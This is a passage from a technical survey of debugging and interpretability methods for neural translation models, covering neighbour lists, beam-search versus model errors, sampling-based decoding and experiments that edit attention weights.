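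Seq2Seq-Vis offers little protection against this. It always returns twenty sentences, however distant they are. The team tried displaying how close the neighbours were, but dropped the display because it varied little and did not help users form hypotheses. The tool also draws a shared neighbour as a larger dot, so a hub could look like a meaningful link between two words. In the *dunkel* case, the analyst took shared neighbours as a sign that two decoder states were alike. A simple check is to look up several unrelated words and see whether the same training sentences keep appearing.

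### Distances on the map

The map adds distortions of its own. For each point $i$, t-SNE converts the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into shares:

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It then arranges the points in two dimensions so that their shares match the original ones as closely as possible ($\sigma_i$ sets the width of the neighbourhood). Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Squared distances of 1 and 4 therefore give the same shares as 101 and 104, even though one point is twice as far away as the other in the first case and only about 1.5% farther in the second.

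Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that t-SNE can show perfectly separate clusters when the groups in the data are barely separated. Conversely, adding a single point between two real clusters made both disappear from the map. Extreme outliers may also end up inside a cluster. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the sizes and relative positions of clusters may be wrong in maps made by t-SNE or by UMAP, another popular method. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that two UMAP runs with the same settings can give different pictures.

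These distortions do not affect the list of neighbours, because the tool computes it from the full vectors. The *he* and *spoke* example is therefore stronger than the Stuttgart one, because both the list and the map support it, while the only evidence for the loop is a picture. To confirm the loop, one could calculate the distance between the two states at *in* and compare it with the distances between other states in the sentence.

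### Which training examples produced the output?

Strobelt and colleagues say that relating states to training samples describes the origin of a model's decisions, but they also call the samples a "proxy". "Proxy" is the safer description, because a sentence can be close to a state without having had any part in shaping the model. In the experiments of Khandelwal and colleagues, for example, medical sentences were useful neighbours for a model that had not trained on them.

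To establish an origin, one would have to remove the example, train the model again and see what changed. For a training example $z'$ and an output $z$, this effect is

$$\ell(z;\, \hat\theta_{-z'}) - \ell(z;\, \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters after normal training, $\hat\theta_{-z'}$ for the parameters after training without $z'$, and $\ell$ for the loss, which is higher when the model gives the output a lower probability. Retraining for every example is far too expensive. *Influence functions* estimate the result from gradients, which describe how each example would shift the parameters, and from the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter.

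In the test by Hanawa and colleagues, the top example according to influence functions belonged to the predicted class in only 37% of cases, well below the figure for similar hidden states. With cosine similarity between gradients, it did so in 99.6% of cases. The most influential example and the most similar one are therefore often different. The low score does not show that influence functions estimate influence badly, because the test measures whether an explanation looks plausible to a user, and an example from another class may still have a large effect on a prediction.

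The same division appears in recent work on large language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces outputs back to trillions of training tokens, compared with 50,000 sentences in Seq2Seq-Vis. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages most similar to a piece of output, and states that this does not estimate the effect of removing them. The Hessian calculation is infeasible for a model of that size.

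*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tries to measure influence itself. Its method updates the model once by gradient ascent and once by gradient descent, then compares the two versions' losses on the training examples. This avoids computing a separate gradient for each example. The estimates agreed strongly with the results of retraining models from scratch, a kind of check that neighbour lists lack.

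Another approach makes the examples part of the prediction. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes PRISM, a model that predicts each token through a set of learned *prototypes* and shows how much each one raised or lowered the token's score. PRISM does not yet identify the documents behind the prototypes. In kNN-MT, stored examples already contribute to the prediction when $\lambda$ is above zero. Each neighbour contributes a known amount to the probability of the next word, and a developer can delete one and recalculate. Seq2Seq-Vis does not use the neighbours to compute translations, so deleting all 50,000 stored sentences would leave every translation unchanged.

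## What does the beam-search tree show, and when is the search to blame?

Unlike the neighbour list in Seq2Seq-Vis, the beam-search tree records part of the process that produced the translation. In the *dunkel* case, the analyst found that *dark* was missing from the tree and concluded that the beam was too narrow. But that conclusion depends on the scores of complete sentences, and the tree has no scores for sentences the search never finished.

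### A search with a beam of two

Suppose a model has reached the end of the *dunkel* sentence and has written *when it*. The numbers here are invented. The beam width $K$ is 2, and the most probable next words are *gets* (0.5) and *is* (0.3), with no other word above 0.1. Beam search keeps and extends both. After *gets*, the model gives *to* a probability of 0.42 and *dark* 0.38. After *is*, it gives *getting* 0.8. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.21 for *gets to*, 0.19 for *gets dark* and 0.24 for *is getting*. The search keeps the two largest and discards *gets dark*.

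*Dark* lost its place to *getting*, a word from another branch, although it was nearly level with *to*. A list of candidates for one position cannot reveal this, because it compares only words that follow the same prefix. If the tree contains only the $K$ survivors of each step, *dark* leaves no trace in it. (An earlier tool by Lee and colleagues, which the next section describes, lets users expand pruned branches.)

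Whether the pruning did any harm depends on how the sentences would have continued. In the table below, "best ending" is the product of the probabilities of the remaining tokens, including the stop token. The two cases differ only in the best-ending value for *gets dark*.

| Partial output | Product at pruning | Kept? | Best ending, case A | Total, case A | Best ending, case B | Total, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
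| *gets to* | 0.21 | yes | 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.3 | 0.063 |
| *is getting* | 0.24 | yes | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.25 | 0.060 |
| *gets dark* | 0.19 | no | 0.9 | 0.171 | 0.2 | 0.038 |

The search returns *gets to the streets* in both cases. Case A is a search error because the model scores the right sentence almost three times as high as the wrong one. Case B is a model error. A beam of three would keep *gets dark* in both cases, but it would change the output only in case A.

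Now suppose the analyst forces *dark*. If *in the streets* is the most probable ending after *gets dark*, the model continues with it in both cases. Forcing the word rules out *gets to*, so the right sentence appears even when the model gives it a lower score than the sentence with *gets to*. The analyst therefore cannot tell from a successful repair whether the mistake was a search error or a model error.

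### Comparing the totals

To distinguish them, the analyst has to compare the total scores of two complete sentences. If $\hat y$ is the output of the search and $y^*$ is a correct translation, the fault is a search error when

$$\log p(y^* \mid x) > \log p(\hat y \mid x)$$

and a model error when the inequality points the other way. The calculation is cheap and involves no search. A program feeds each finished sentence to the decoder as a forced prefix and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, including the stop token. If the search normally ranks outputs by an adjusted score, for example one divided by length, the comparison has to use the same adjustment.

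In the *dunkel* case, Strobelt and colleagues state that *dark* leads to a "globally more likely sentence", but they give no total probability for either sentence in their text. A search error is plausible, since *to* and *dark* were nearly tied, but the published evidence also fits a model error. The correct ending, *gets dark in the streets*, is one word longer than *gets to the streets*, and each extra word multiplies the total probability by a number below 1.

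Rerunning the sentence with a larger $K$ is a less decisive check. If the correct translation appears, the narrow beam was very probably at fault. If it doesn't, the beam may still be too narrow, or the model may give the correct translation a lower score. There may also be several correct translations, so the analyst should try a few wordings before blaming the model. If *gets dark in the streets* scores lower than the model's output, *grows dark in the streets* might still score higher.

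### What the model scores highest

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often beam search misses the highest-scoring output. They counted every such miss as a search error, whether or not the missed output was a good translation. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines search errors the same way. This definition is broader than the analyst's test, which counts only misses of a *correct* sentence with a higher score.

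Scoring every possible output is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne avoided most of this work by exploiting the fact that each additional token lowers the total score. Their method starts with the score of the beam-search output as a lower bound. It then extends one partial output at a time until it is complete or its score falls below the bound. Whenever a completed output has a higher score, that score becomes the new bound.

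In case A above, the bound starts at 0.063. The partial output *gets dark* scores 0.19, so the method extends it to the end and raises the bound to 0.171. It also starts extending *is getting*, which scores 0.24, but stops when further words bring the score below 0.171. The method is too slow for everyday translation, but it always finds the highest-scoring output.

The test set was 2,169 English news sentences, which a Transformer translated into German:

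| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to the reference | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, $K = 10$ | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's highest-scoring translation was empty, containing only the stop token. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the highest-scoring output for 53.6% of the sentences.

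An invented example shows how an empty translation can score higher than a good one. If a good translation has 30 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.0012. An empty translation contains only the stop token, so it scores higher if the model gives that token a probability of 0.002 at the first position. A narrow beam will usually discard such an improbable first token, but exact search will not. Long sentences are the most vulnerable because their translations have the smallest probabilities. In the experiment, the empty translation had the highest score for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

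The problem occurred across architectures, affecting 47.7% of sentences with an LSTM and 25.8% with a larger and better Transformer. Beam search produced usable translations from all these models because its search errors hid their model errors. Stahlberg and Byrne call this dependence on "just the right amount" of search error highly unsatisfactory.

They then constrained the output length to test whether length was the whole problem. When they required at least a quarter of the source length, many outputs were only slightly longer than the minimum. When they required exact search to match the length of the beam-search output, it scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. They ran this test on the 48.3% of sentences for which the slower calculation was feasible. So at a given length, beam search missed little that affected quality, and the drop in quality came from comparing outputs of different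 lengths. An analyst who finds that a longer correct sentence loses to a shorter wrong one has found a model error, but the cause may be the general bias towards short outputs rather than the word *dunkel*.

### Why a wider beam can make translations worse

A wider beam finds outputs with higher scores, which with these models were often shorter. In one experiment in *Neural Machine Translation*, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) calls this the "beam search curse". According to *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019), Cohen and Beck found the same decline in image captioning and summarisation, and a separate 2018 study traced part of the decline to training data in which the target sentence was an exact copy of the source.

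The usual remedy is *length normalisation*, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the 30-token example, the good translation averages −0.22 per token and the empty one −6.2, so the good one scores much higher. On the same 48.3% of sentences, normalisation raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 but lowered that of beam search with $K = 10$ from 37.0 to 36.3. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation corrects the length of translations but not the underlying model.

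Widening the beam is therefore a reasonable test for one sentence but a risky general fix. A larger $K$ might restore *dark* in the *dunkel* sentence but cut words from other sentences, so a developer would need to check the whole test set before changing the setting.

### How current translation systems choose their output

Beam search is still used, including with large language models, but its effect varies by language. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) tested beam widths from 1 to 7 with the encoder-decoder NLLB-200 and the decoder-only Tower+. When NLLB-200 translated from English into 124 languages, the widest beam helped with roughly half of them.

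Hirak and colleagues measured the gain both as the increase in the probability the model gives to its output and as the increase in translation quality, scored by overlap with a reference translation. They tried to predict both gains for 364 language pairs from properties such as the target language's word order and the amount of text available in it. For NLLB-200, these properties explained 53% of the variation in the probability gain but only 9% of the variation in the quality gain. The properties therefore predict fairly well for which languages a narrow beam misses higher-probability outputs, but finding those outputs does not reliably improve the translation.

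Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Salute the Classic*, suggested after tests with Llama 2 that the old problems of beam search may not apply to large language models. Many recent systems choose their output without beam search. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, study a two-step method that, according to earlier work they cite, produces translations closer to human preferences than beam search does. The model generates a pool of complete candidates by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a separate measure of quality then selects one. Their experiments used 1,024 candidates per sentence and excluded very improbable tokens from the sampling.

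One way to select is *reranking*, in which a trained model estimates the quality of each candidate from the source alone. Another is *minimum Bayes risk* decoding (MBR), which selects the candidate that is most similar to the others on average:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} u(y, y')$$

Here $C$ is the pool and $u$ measures the similarity of two translations. With 1,024 candidates, this takes about a million comparisons.

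MBR can correct some of the faults that the comparison of totals classifies as model errors. Suppose a pool of five contains *gets to the streets* twice and *gets dark*, *grows dark* and *is getting dark in the streets* once each. The wrong sentence is the most frequent, and the model may well give it the highest score. If the three correct sentences have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.3 to the wrong one, and identical sentences have a similarity of 1, each correct sentence averages 0.68 and the wrong one 0.58, so MBR selects a correct one. The model had spread the probability of the right meaning over several wordings, so each was less frequent than the wrong sentence. Developers can fix such an error by changing the rule for choosing the output, without changing the model's parameters.

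For such a system, the analyst checks whether the pool contains a correct translation. If it does, the selection step is at fault; otherwise, either the model gives correct translations too little probability or the pool is too small. A translation with probability $p$ appears in a pool of $N$ independent samples with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.001$ and $N = 1{,}024$, this is about 64%, so even a pool this large would lack the translation about 36% of the time.

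Garcia Gilabert and colleagues measured how quickly larger candidate pools stop helping. With a 2-billion-parameter version of Tower+, about 60% of sentences had reached 95% of their possible improvement by 128 candidates, while the rest kept improving with more. The best predictor of a sentence's total improvement was the *entropy* of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Across four models, its rank correlation with the improvement ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 for MBR and from 0.35 to 0.43 for reranking. The higher figures for MBR may be partly an artifact, because the same quality measure was used to select and grade the translations. Entropy did not predict well how many candidates a sentence needed.

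Systems that generate text by sampling have no beam-search tree. An analyst could run a beam search on the same model and inspect its tree, but that search did not produce the faulty translation. The next-token probabilities remain useful because sampling also depends on them.

### Exploring the alternatives

The tree can also help when there is no error to explain. Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate this with a summarisation model and a news sentence in which the Russian defence minister, Ivanov, calls for a joint front against terrorism. The user forces the model to use different words from the candidate list. Replacing *for* with *on* leads the model to add *on world leaders*, which keeps the sentence grammatical. Changing the first word from *russian* to *moscow* or *russia* makes the summary shorter but preserves its meaning. The four summaries in the example range from five to thirteen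 words.

The alternatives to the model's first choices had fairly high probabilities, so a small difference at one position can determine the length of the whole summary. Comparing the summaries' total probabilities would not identify the best one, because each added token lowers the total, which favors shorter summaries. If every token had a probability of 0.7, a five-token summary would be about 17 times as probable as a thirteen-token one. Strobelt and colleagues instead added ways to constrain the length and wording of the output.

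Forcing a word repairs one output, but a developer usually wants a rule that works for many inputs. *GenNI* (Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of the same name for a model that turns tables of data into sentences. Before each word, the model chooses one of a small set of *control states*, which correspond roughly to kinds of content. In a model for restaurant descriptions, for example, one state covers the restaurant's name and another the type of food. Users can explore the beam tree and change these choices, or write a sentence and let the tool infer its control states. The resulting sequence of states becomes a constraint, and beam search considers only outputs that match it.

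In their example, a user wants descriptions that mention only the cuisine and the type of establishment. She derives a constraint from *the phoenix is a french pub* and applies it to other restaurants. For a pub called Strada, the model writes the name twice and invents a cuisine, because the constraint requires two words for the name and one for the food. She could not have found this fault from the original example alone. She changes the constraint to allow names of any length and make the cuisine optional, and the new output is correct.

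Beam search needs only next-token probabilities, so the same kind of tree works for decoder-only language models. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) builds an editing tool around this tree. In one example, GPT-2 writes that the United States is *a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants*. The tool marks the repetition, and the user chooses the second-best branch, which continues *from all over the globe*. The repetitive branch had the highest probability, so the user is overruling the model's ranking rather than correcting a search failure.

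In *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023), an earlier paper on the tool, Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues examined how much useful material the losing branches contain. They ranked each tree's branches by how long they survived, then counted the relevant words in them, such as names of countries after a prompt about the world economy. In the longest run of one model, the winning branch contained 27 relevant words, the next rank 41, and the ranks after that 30, 4 and 1. They conclude that beams wider than four are rarely worth inspecting. These are raw counts from two models and a few prompts, and a relevant word is not necessarily a correct one, so the result is a rough guide to where to look.

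The same paper describes an error that a wider beam probably wouldn't fix. The team asked a language model which red berries grow on small green bushes, and *raspberries* was not among its three most probable answers. When they added an instruction not to use the word *raspberries*, that word became the most probable answer. The tree displayed the alternatives with their probabilities, which showed that the model's own ranking was wrong.

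A tree can mislead when entropy is high, meaning that many tokens have similar probabilities. One of the linguists who tried generAItor pointed out that the few branches shown then look like the model's main options, although many others are almost as probable. The linguist suggested showing several hundred candidates on request. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found that the sentences that gain most from a larger pool of candidates also have high entropy, so a narrow tree omits the most alternatives for the sentences that would benefit most from them.

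## What happens when attention weights are changed during decoding?

Forcing a word overrules the model's prediction. An attention edit leaves the prediction to the model and changes what it receives from the source.

### Replacing the weights at one step

At target position $t$, the program discards the model's weights, accepts a new set $\alpha'_{ti}$ from a person or another program, and repeats the last part of the calculation:

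$$c'_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha'_{ti}\, h_i, \qquad p'(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(s_t, c'_t)\big)$$

Nothing else at this step changes, so any difference between the old and new probabilities comes from the weights.

*Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017) describes a web page with an expandable beam-search tree and a slider for the attention weight of each source word. When the user moves a slider, the tool recalculates the probabilities of the next word.

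The main example uses an English-Korean model and the sentence *As a bass player, he is known for his highly distinctive tone and phrasing*. Korean has one word for tone of voice (*eojo*) and another for the timbre of an instrument (*eumsaek*). With high weights on *highly* and *tone*, the model favours *eojo*. When the user gives more weight to *distinctive*, it favours *eumsaek*, which is correct for a bass player.

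The encoder state for *distinctive* also depends on the rest of the sentence, so it may well contain information about the bass player, even though the word itself has nothing to do with music. In this sentence, the state for *tone* was not the most useful one for translating *tone*. Lee and colleagues offer only examples like this one, so it is unclear how often moving a slider changes a word.

Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate attention editing in Seq2Seq-Vis on their date-conversion model, which splits its attention between an 8 and a 9 in the source while producing the last digits of a year. The user moves the attention to one of the two digits and compares the output before and after the change. Dates suit this test because each digit of the year has one correct source. If the output digit changes with the weights, the model is copying from whichever position receives the attention.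 If it stays the same, the information must also be reaching the prediction by another route, such as the decoder state or a neighbouring encoder state.

### Why some edits change the word and others do not

A small invented model shows how the two routes combine. Suppose only two words, A and B, are in competition, and the contributions to the prediction simply add up:

$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

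Here $u_i$ measures how strongly source position $i$ favours A over B, and $b$ measures the same for the decoder state. Suppose the three source positions have $u_i$ values of +2, −1 and −3.

| Attention weights | Contribution of the source | Probability of A if $b = 0$ | Probability of A if $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (the model's own) | +0.6 | 65% | 97% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (edited) | −1.4 | 20% | 83% |
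| 0, 0, 1 (edited) | −3.0 | 5% | 50% |

If the decoder state is neutral, moving weight to the third position changes the output from A to B. If the decoder state strongly favours A, the output is still A after the same edit. The edit lowers the left side of the equation by 2 in both cases, so the attention influences the score equally. A user who looks only at the chosen word would see a large effect in the first case and none in the second, so they should also compare the probabilities.

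The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so the source contribution always lies between −3 and +2. The extremes occur when one position has all the weight, so in a model like this, a user can find the full range of possible effects by giving all the attention to each source word in turn. With $b = 3$, no set of weights can make B more probable than A.

Real models do not simply add the contributions. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) gives a common formula in which the model joins the context vector to the decoder state, multiplies the result by a matrix and applies the tanh function, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. If the decoder state has already pushed a number close to 1, the context vector can hardly raise it further. Putting all the attention on each source word in turn is still a quick test,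 but the true extremes may occur when attention is spread over several words.

### Searching for weights that favour a word

Lee and colleagues also let a program choose the weights. The user names a token $y$, and the program looks for the weights that make it most probable:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \log p(y \mid \alpha, s_t, h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0, \;\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

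The program adjusts the scores that go into the softmax rather than the weights themselves, because the softmax guarantees that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. It starts from the logarithms of the model's own weights, which the softmax turns back into the same weights. It then repeatedly calculates the gradient and moves the scores a little in the direction that raises the probability of $y$.

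In the invented model, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the score at position $i$ is $\alpha_i (u_i - \bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the weighted average of the $u$ values. For the original weights, this gives +0.84, −0.48 and −0.36. Adding these numbers to the scores changes the weights to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 and raises the probability of A from 65% to 81% (with $b = 0$). Further steps move nearly all the weight to the first position and raise the probability of A to 88%. Because the gradient contains the factor $\alpha_i$, a source word that starts with almost no weight gains weight very slowly, even if attending to it would greatly raise the probability of A.

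Lee and colleagues use the search to make attention easier to read. A Korean translation of the bass player sentence can begin with either *bass* or *he*, and the model's weights for the first word were 0.14 on *bass* and 0.07 on *he*. The model computes these weights before it chooses a word, so they reflect several possible openings at once. After the model chooses, the program can search for weights that favour that word. Doing this for the whole sentence produced a picture with clearer links between the English and Korean words.

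But that picture shows weights the model did not use. In the invented model, searching for weights that favor B would move all the attention to the third position and give B a probability of 95%. The program can therefore produce an equally clear picture for the word the model rejected.

A failed search is more informative than a failed manual edit. In the *dunkel* case, moving all the attention onto *dunkel* tests only one set of weights, whereas a search for weights that favor *dark* can also find a useful mixture. If *to* still scored higher than *dark* after the search, the analyst could rule out the weights at that step as the cause. She should repeat the search from several starting points, since a gradient method can stop at a local optimum.

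### How many words survive contradictory weights?

Moradi and colleagues begin with a German sentence that ends *für alle verfügbar machen* ("make accessible to everyone"). Their model wrote *accessible* with most of its attention on *verfügbar*. When they removed all attention from *verfügbar* and gave most of it to *alle* ("everyone"), the model still wrote *accessible*. A person looking at the two sets of weights would give contradictory explanations of why the model wrote that word.

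They then measured how often this happens in translations totaling 139,465 tokens. At each token, they tried three kinds of contradictory weights: a random shuffle that moved the largest weight to another word, equal weights for all source words, and the original weights without the largest one. They counted a token as preserved if the model still chose it. To see how sensitive the model was, they also tried four edits not meant to contradict the original weights.

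| New weights | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| **At least one of these three** | **68%** | **21%** |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the last encoder state | 20% | 2% |
| Only the encoder state with the largest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Largest weight kept, the rest made equal | 86% | 86% |

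Function words, which here include punctuation and the end-of-sentence token as well as words such as *the* and *of*, make up 68% of the output. For about 53% of all tokens, at least one contradictory set of weights left the token unchanged. The true figure is probably higher, because three attempts do not cover every possible set of weights.

The end-of-sentence token remained in 94% of cases, so Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention to debug translations that stop too early. They suggest that the model ends the sentence based on hidden units that track the translation's length, which earlier research had found. When they set all the weights to zero, the comma was the only function word that remained.

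Survival rates for content words varied widely, from 88% for *bit* and 73% for *states* to 29% for *just*. The decoder can often predict *bit* and *states* from the preceding words, as in *a little bit* and *United States*, with little information from the source.

### Two readings of the result

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. They argue that a justification for a decision should rule out contradictory ones, and attention weights did not do this for about half of the tokens.

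The same table also supports a more favourable reading. Of the content words, 79% changed under all three contradictory edits, whereas the single encoder state with the largest weight was enough to preserve 83%. For most content words, the attention did point to a state that the model needed. On this reading, the experiment shows how much each prediction depends on the current attention step, and the decoder could largely predict the surviving words from its own state. If a wrong word survives every attention edit, an analyst should look at the prefix and the decoder state instead.

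The counts record only whether the most probable token stayed the same, so a fall in its probability from 97% to 83%, as in the invented model, would count as no effect. Some of the contradictions may also be only apparent. *Alle* stands directly before *verfügbar*, and the encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so the state for *alle* may contain much of the information about *verfügbar*. The model could then have taken the same information from different positions in the two runs.

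Moradi and colleagues took the random shuffle from *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Jain and Wallace argued against reading attention weights as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued the other side in the same year. Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers, which have only a few possible labels, so the answer can easily stay the same after an edit. An unchanged output is more striking in a translation model, where each token is one of tens of thousands of options.

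The most direct reply to the sceptics is that a model can have more than one sufficient basis for choosing a word. *Verfügbar* may still have contributed when the model wrote *accessible*, even if *alle* would have been enough. The sceptics can answer that an explanation should show what the model would have written with different attention, which the weights alone do not show. Both sides could accept that someone has to edit the attention to find out.

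Part of the disagreement comes from expecting attention to fall only on the source word that a dictionary would pair with the output word. Ghader and Monz compared attention with human word alignments for 508 German-English sentence pairs. Attention differed from the human alignments almost twice as much for verbs as for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns on average. People had linked each verb to an average of 1.2 source words, while the model spread its attention more widely. Ghader and Monz conclude that the model needs those other words to translate a verb. A user who moves all of this attention to the matching German verb may therefore remove information that the model was using.

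*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* provides more recent evidence from speech recognition and speech translation. It measures how much the predictions change when random parts of each recording are blanked out, repeating this 20,000 times, and compares the resulting map of relevant audio with the attention weights. With the weights averaged over heads and layers, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.63 for the two multilingual models. Blanking out encoder states instead of audio gave correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 across all the models. The increase suggests that part of the mismatch arises because the encoder mixes information from different parts of the recording.

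The title equates a correlation of about 0.5 with half of the explanation, which overstates the relationship, because two quantities with that correlation share only a quarter of their variation. Single heads had lower correlations than averages did. In the smallest model, single heads ranged from about −0.02 to 0.52, compared with 0.59 for the average of the best layer.

Transcribing the test set and saving the attention took about two and a half minutes with the smallest model, while calculating the maps of relevant audio took about 27 hours. Attention is therefore a quick way to decide which source positions to edit first when debugging, provided that the user then makes the edit.

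### Choosing a head in a Transformer

In a Transformer, the user first needs to know which heads are worth editing. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) tested every head in two encoder-decoder models: OPUS-MT, a small English-German model with six layers of eight heads, and a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200.

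In the chosen task, the useful words are easy to identify. English *it* becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, which may be in the previous sentence. The models received the previous sentence or sentences in both languages and had to give the correct pronoun a higher probability than the wrong ones. They did so in about 78% to 79% of cases.

For each head, the team set the weight from the pronoun to a relevant word at 0.01 or 0.99. They left the scores of all other words alone, so that those words kept their proportions to one another. For a single word $j$, the new score that gives it a weight of $C$ is

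$$z'_j = \log\left(\frac{C}{1-C} \sum_{k \neq j} \exp(z_k)\right)$$

In the invented model, this method changes the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and the probability of A becomes 27%. The edit in the table above also raised the third weight to 0.5, but it took all the added weight from the first position, and the probability of A became 20%. A report of an attention edit should therefore list the words that lost weight as well as the one that gained it.

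In OPUS-MT, several cross-attention heads gave a large weight to the English pronoun while the model was choosing the German one. Only two of the prominent ones responded to the edit, one of them weakly. The strongest response came from a head in the decoder's self-attention, which links the German pronoun to the German noun it stands for. Lowering that weight cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and raising it added more than 5. This makes sense, because *it* does not reveal the gender of a German noun, whereas the German text usually does. In NLLB-200, too, the most responsive heads were in the decoder's self-attention. (The preceding German text was a human translation, so in practice an error there could mislead the same heads.)

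Other heads normally gave little weight to the relevant word but improved the results when the team forced them to give it more. Someone looking at the weights alone would have ignored these heads and chosen several that made no difference. The team then trained promising heads in OPUS-MT to give more weight to the relevant words. This raised accuracy by up to 5 points without lowering overall translation quality, so the gains did not depend on forcing the weights to change.

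### When other heads or later layers make up the difference

If changing a head's weights does not affect the prediction, the head may be irrelevant to it, or another head may supply the same information. Later layers can also compensate, because each decoder layer adds its result to the vector from the layer below and computes new attention weights from the sum. If an edit in layer 5 removes information about *dunkel*, the query in layer 6 changes, and a head there may give *dunkel* more weight than before.

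A user can check whether later layers compensated for an attention edit by running the edit twice, once normally and once with all later attention weights fixed at their original values. If the output changes only when the later weights are fixed, the later layers compensated. If it does not change in either run, the user can edit several heads at once to test whether they carry the same information in parallel.

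The same research group has since studied four decoder-only language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, in which self-attention links an output word to the source (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*). In the smaller version of EuroLLM, one head in layer 14 gave a large weight to the source counterpart of an ambiguous word. The team varied this weight between 0.01 and 0.99 and found no statistically significant change in accuracy.

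Mąka and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant heads, and name one in layer 15 that makes a similar link. Editing both heads together would test this hypothesis directly. Their 2024 work gives a reason for caution. When they edited pairs of heads that each improved accuracy, less than 30% of the improvement overlapped, so those heads mostly contributed different things. However, heads that respond to an edit are also the least likely to have substitutes.

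Testing every combination of attention head and link between words takes thousands of runs, even for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The 2026 study therefore calculated how a small change in each attention weight would affect the gap between the right word and the wrong one, and averaged this gradient over the whole dataset to rank the combinations. In most tests, the team edited only the top 3%, which reduced the computation by more than 96%. The ranking was useful but imperfect, so the team still used the edits for the final measurements.

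This shortcut is much less safe for a single sentence. When Maka and colleagues raised a weight step by step, the gradients for individual examples rose and fell and even changed sign, although the average was regular. A small increase in attention might therefore help a translation while a large one harms it. Lee and colleagues' slider helps here because it lets the user watch the probability over the whole range.

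The study also compared temporary edits with training. Forcing one EuroLLM head to give more weight to the relevant word raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points from 83.1%, and training the head to do so raised it by 2.7. For another head, the edit added 3.6 points but training added only 1.0. A successful edit can therefore point to a promising repair, but training may not achieve the same gain.

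### Weights the model never met in training

During training, the prediction step learned to use context vectors produced by the model's own attention. Editing the attention weights can produce context vectors unlike any that occurred in training. If the output then goes wrong, the cause may be the missing source word or the unfamiliar vector.

Moradi and colleagues also tested setting all the attention weights to zero. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so the model had never received an all-zero context vector. They infer from the near-total failure that even function words need some basic information about the source. The result fits that view, but an all-zero vector might also disrupt a prediction that did not need the source.

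Their other edits show that the choice of new weights matters. Equal weights preserved 53% of function words and a random shuffle only 33%, although both discarded the model's estimate of which word was relevant. Moradi and colleagues suggest that a shuffle adds misleading noise because it usually fills the context vector with the state of one arbitrary word, whereas equal weights favour no word. Even the mildest edit, which kept the largest weight and evened out the rest, changed 14% of the tokens, so an attention edit meant to change one word may change others too.

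A comparison edit can help to show whether an output changed because a particular source word lost attention or because the attention weights were disturbed at all. Suppose moving 0.4 of the attention from *dunkel* to *Straßen* makes *dark* much less probable. The analyst can then move a similar amount between two other source words. If the probability of *dark* falls just as much, the model is reacting to the disturbance, and the first edit provides little evidence that *dark* depends on attention to *dunkel*.

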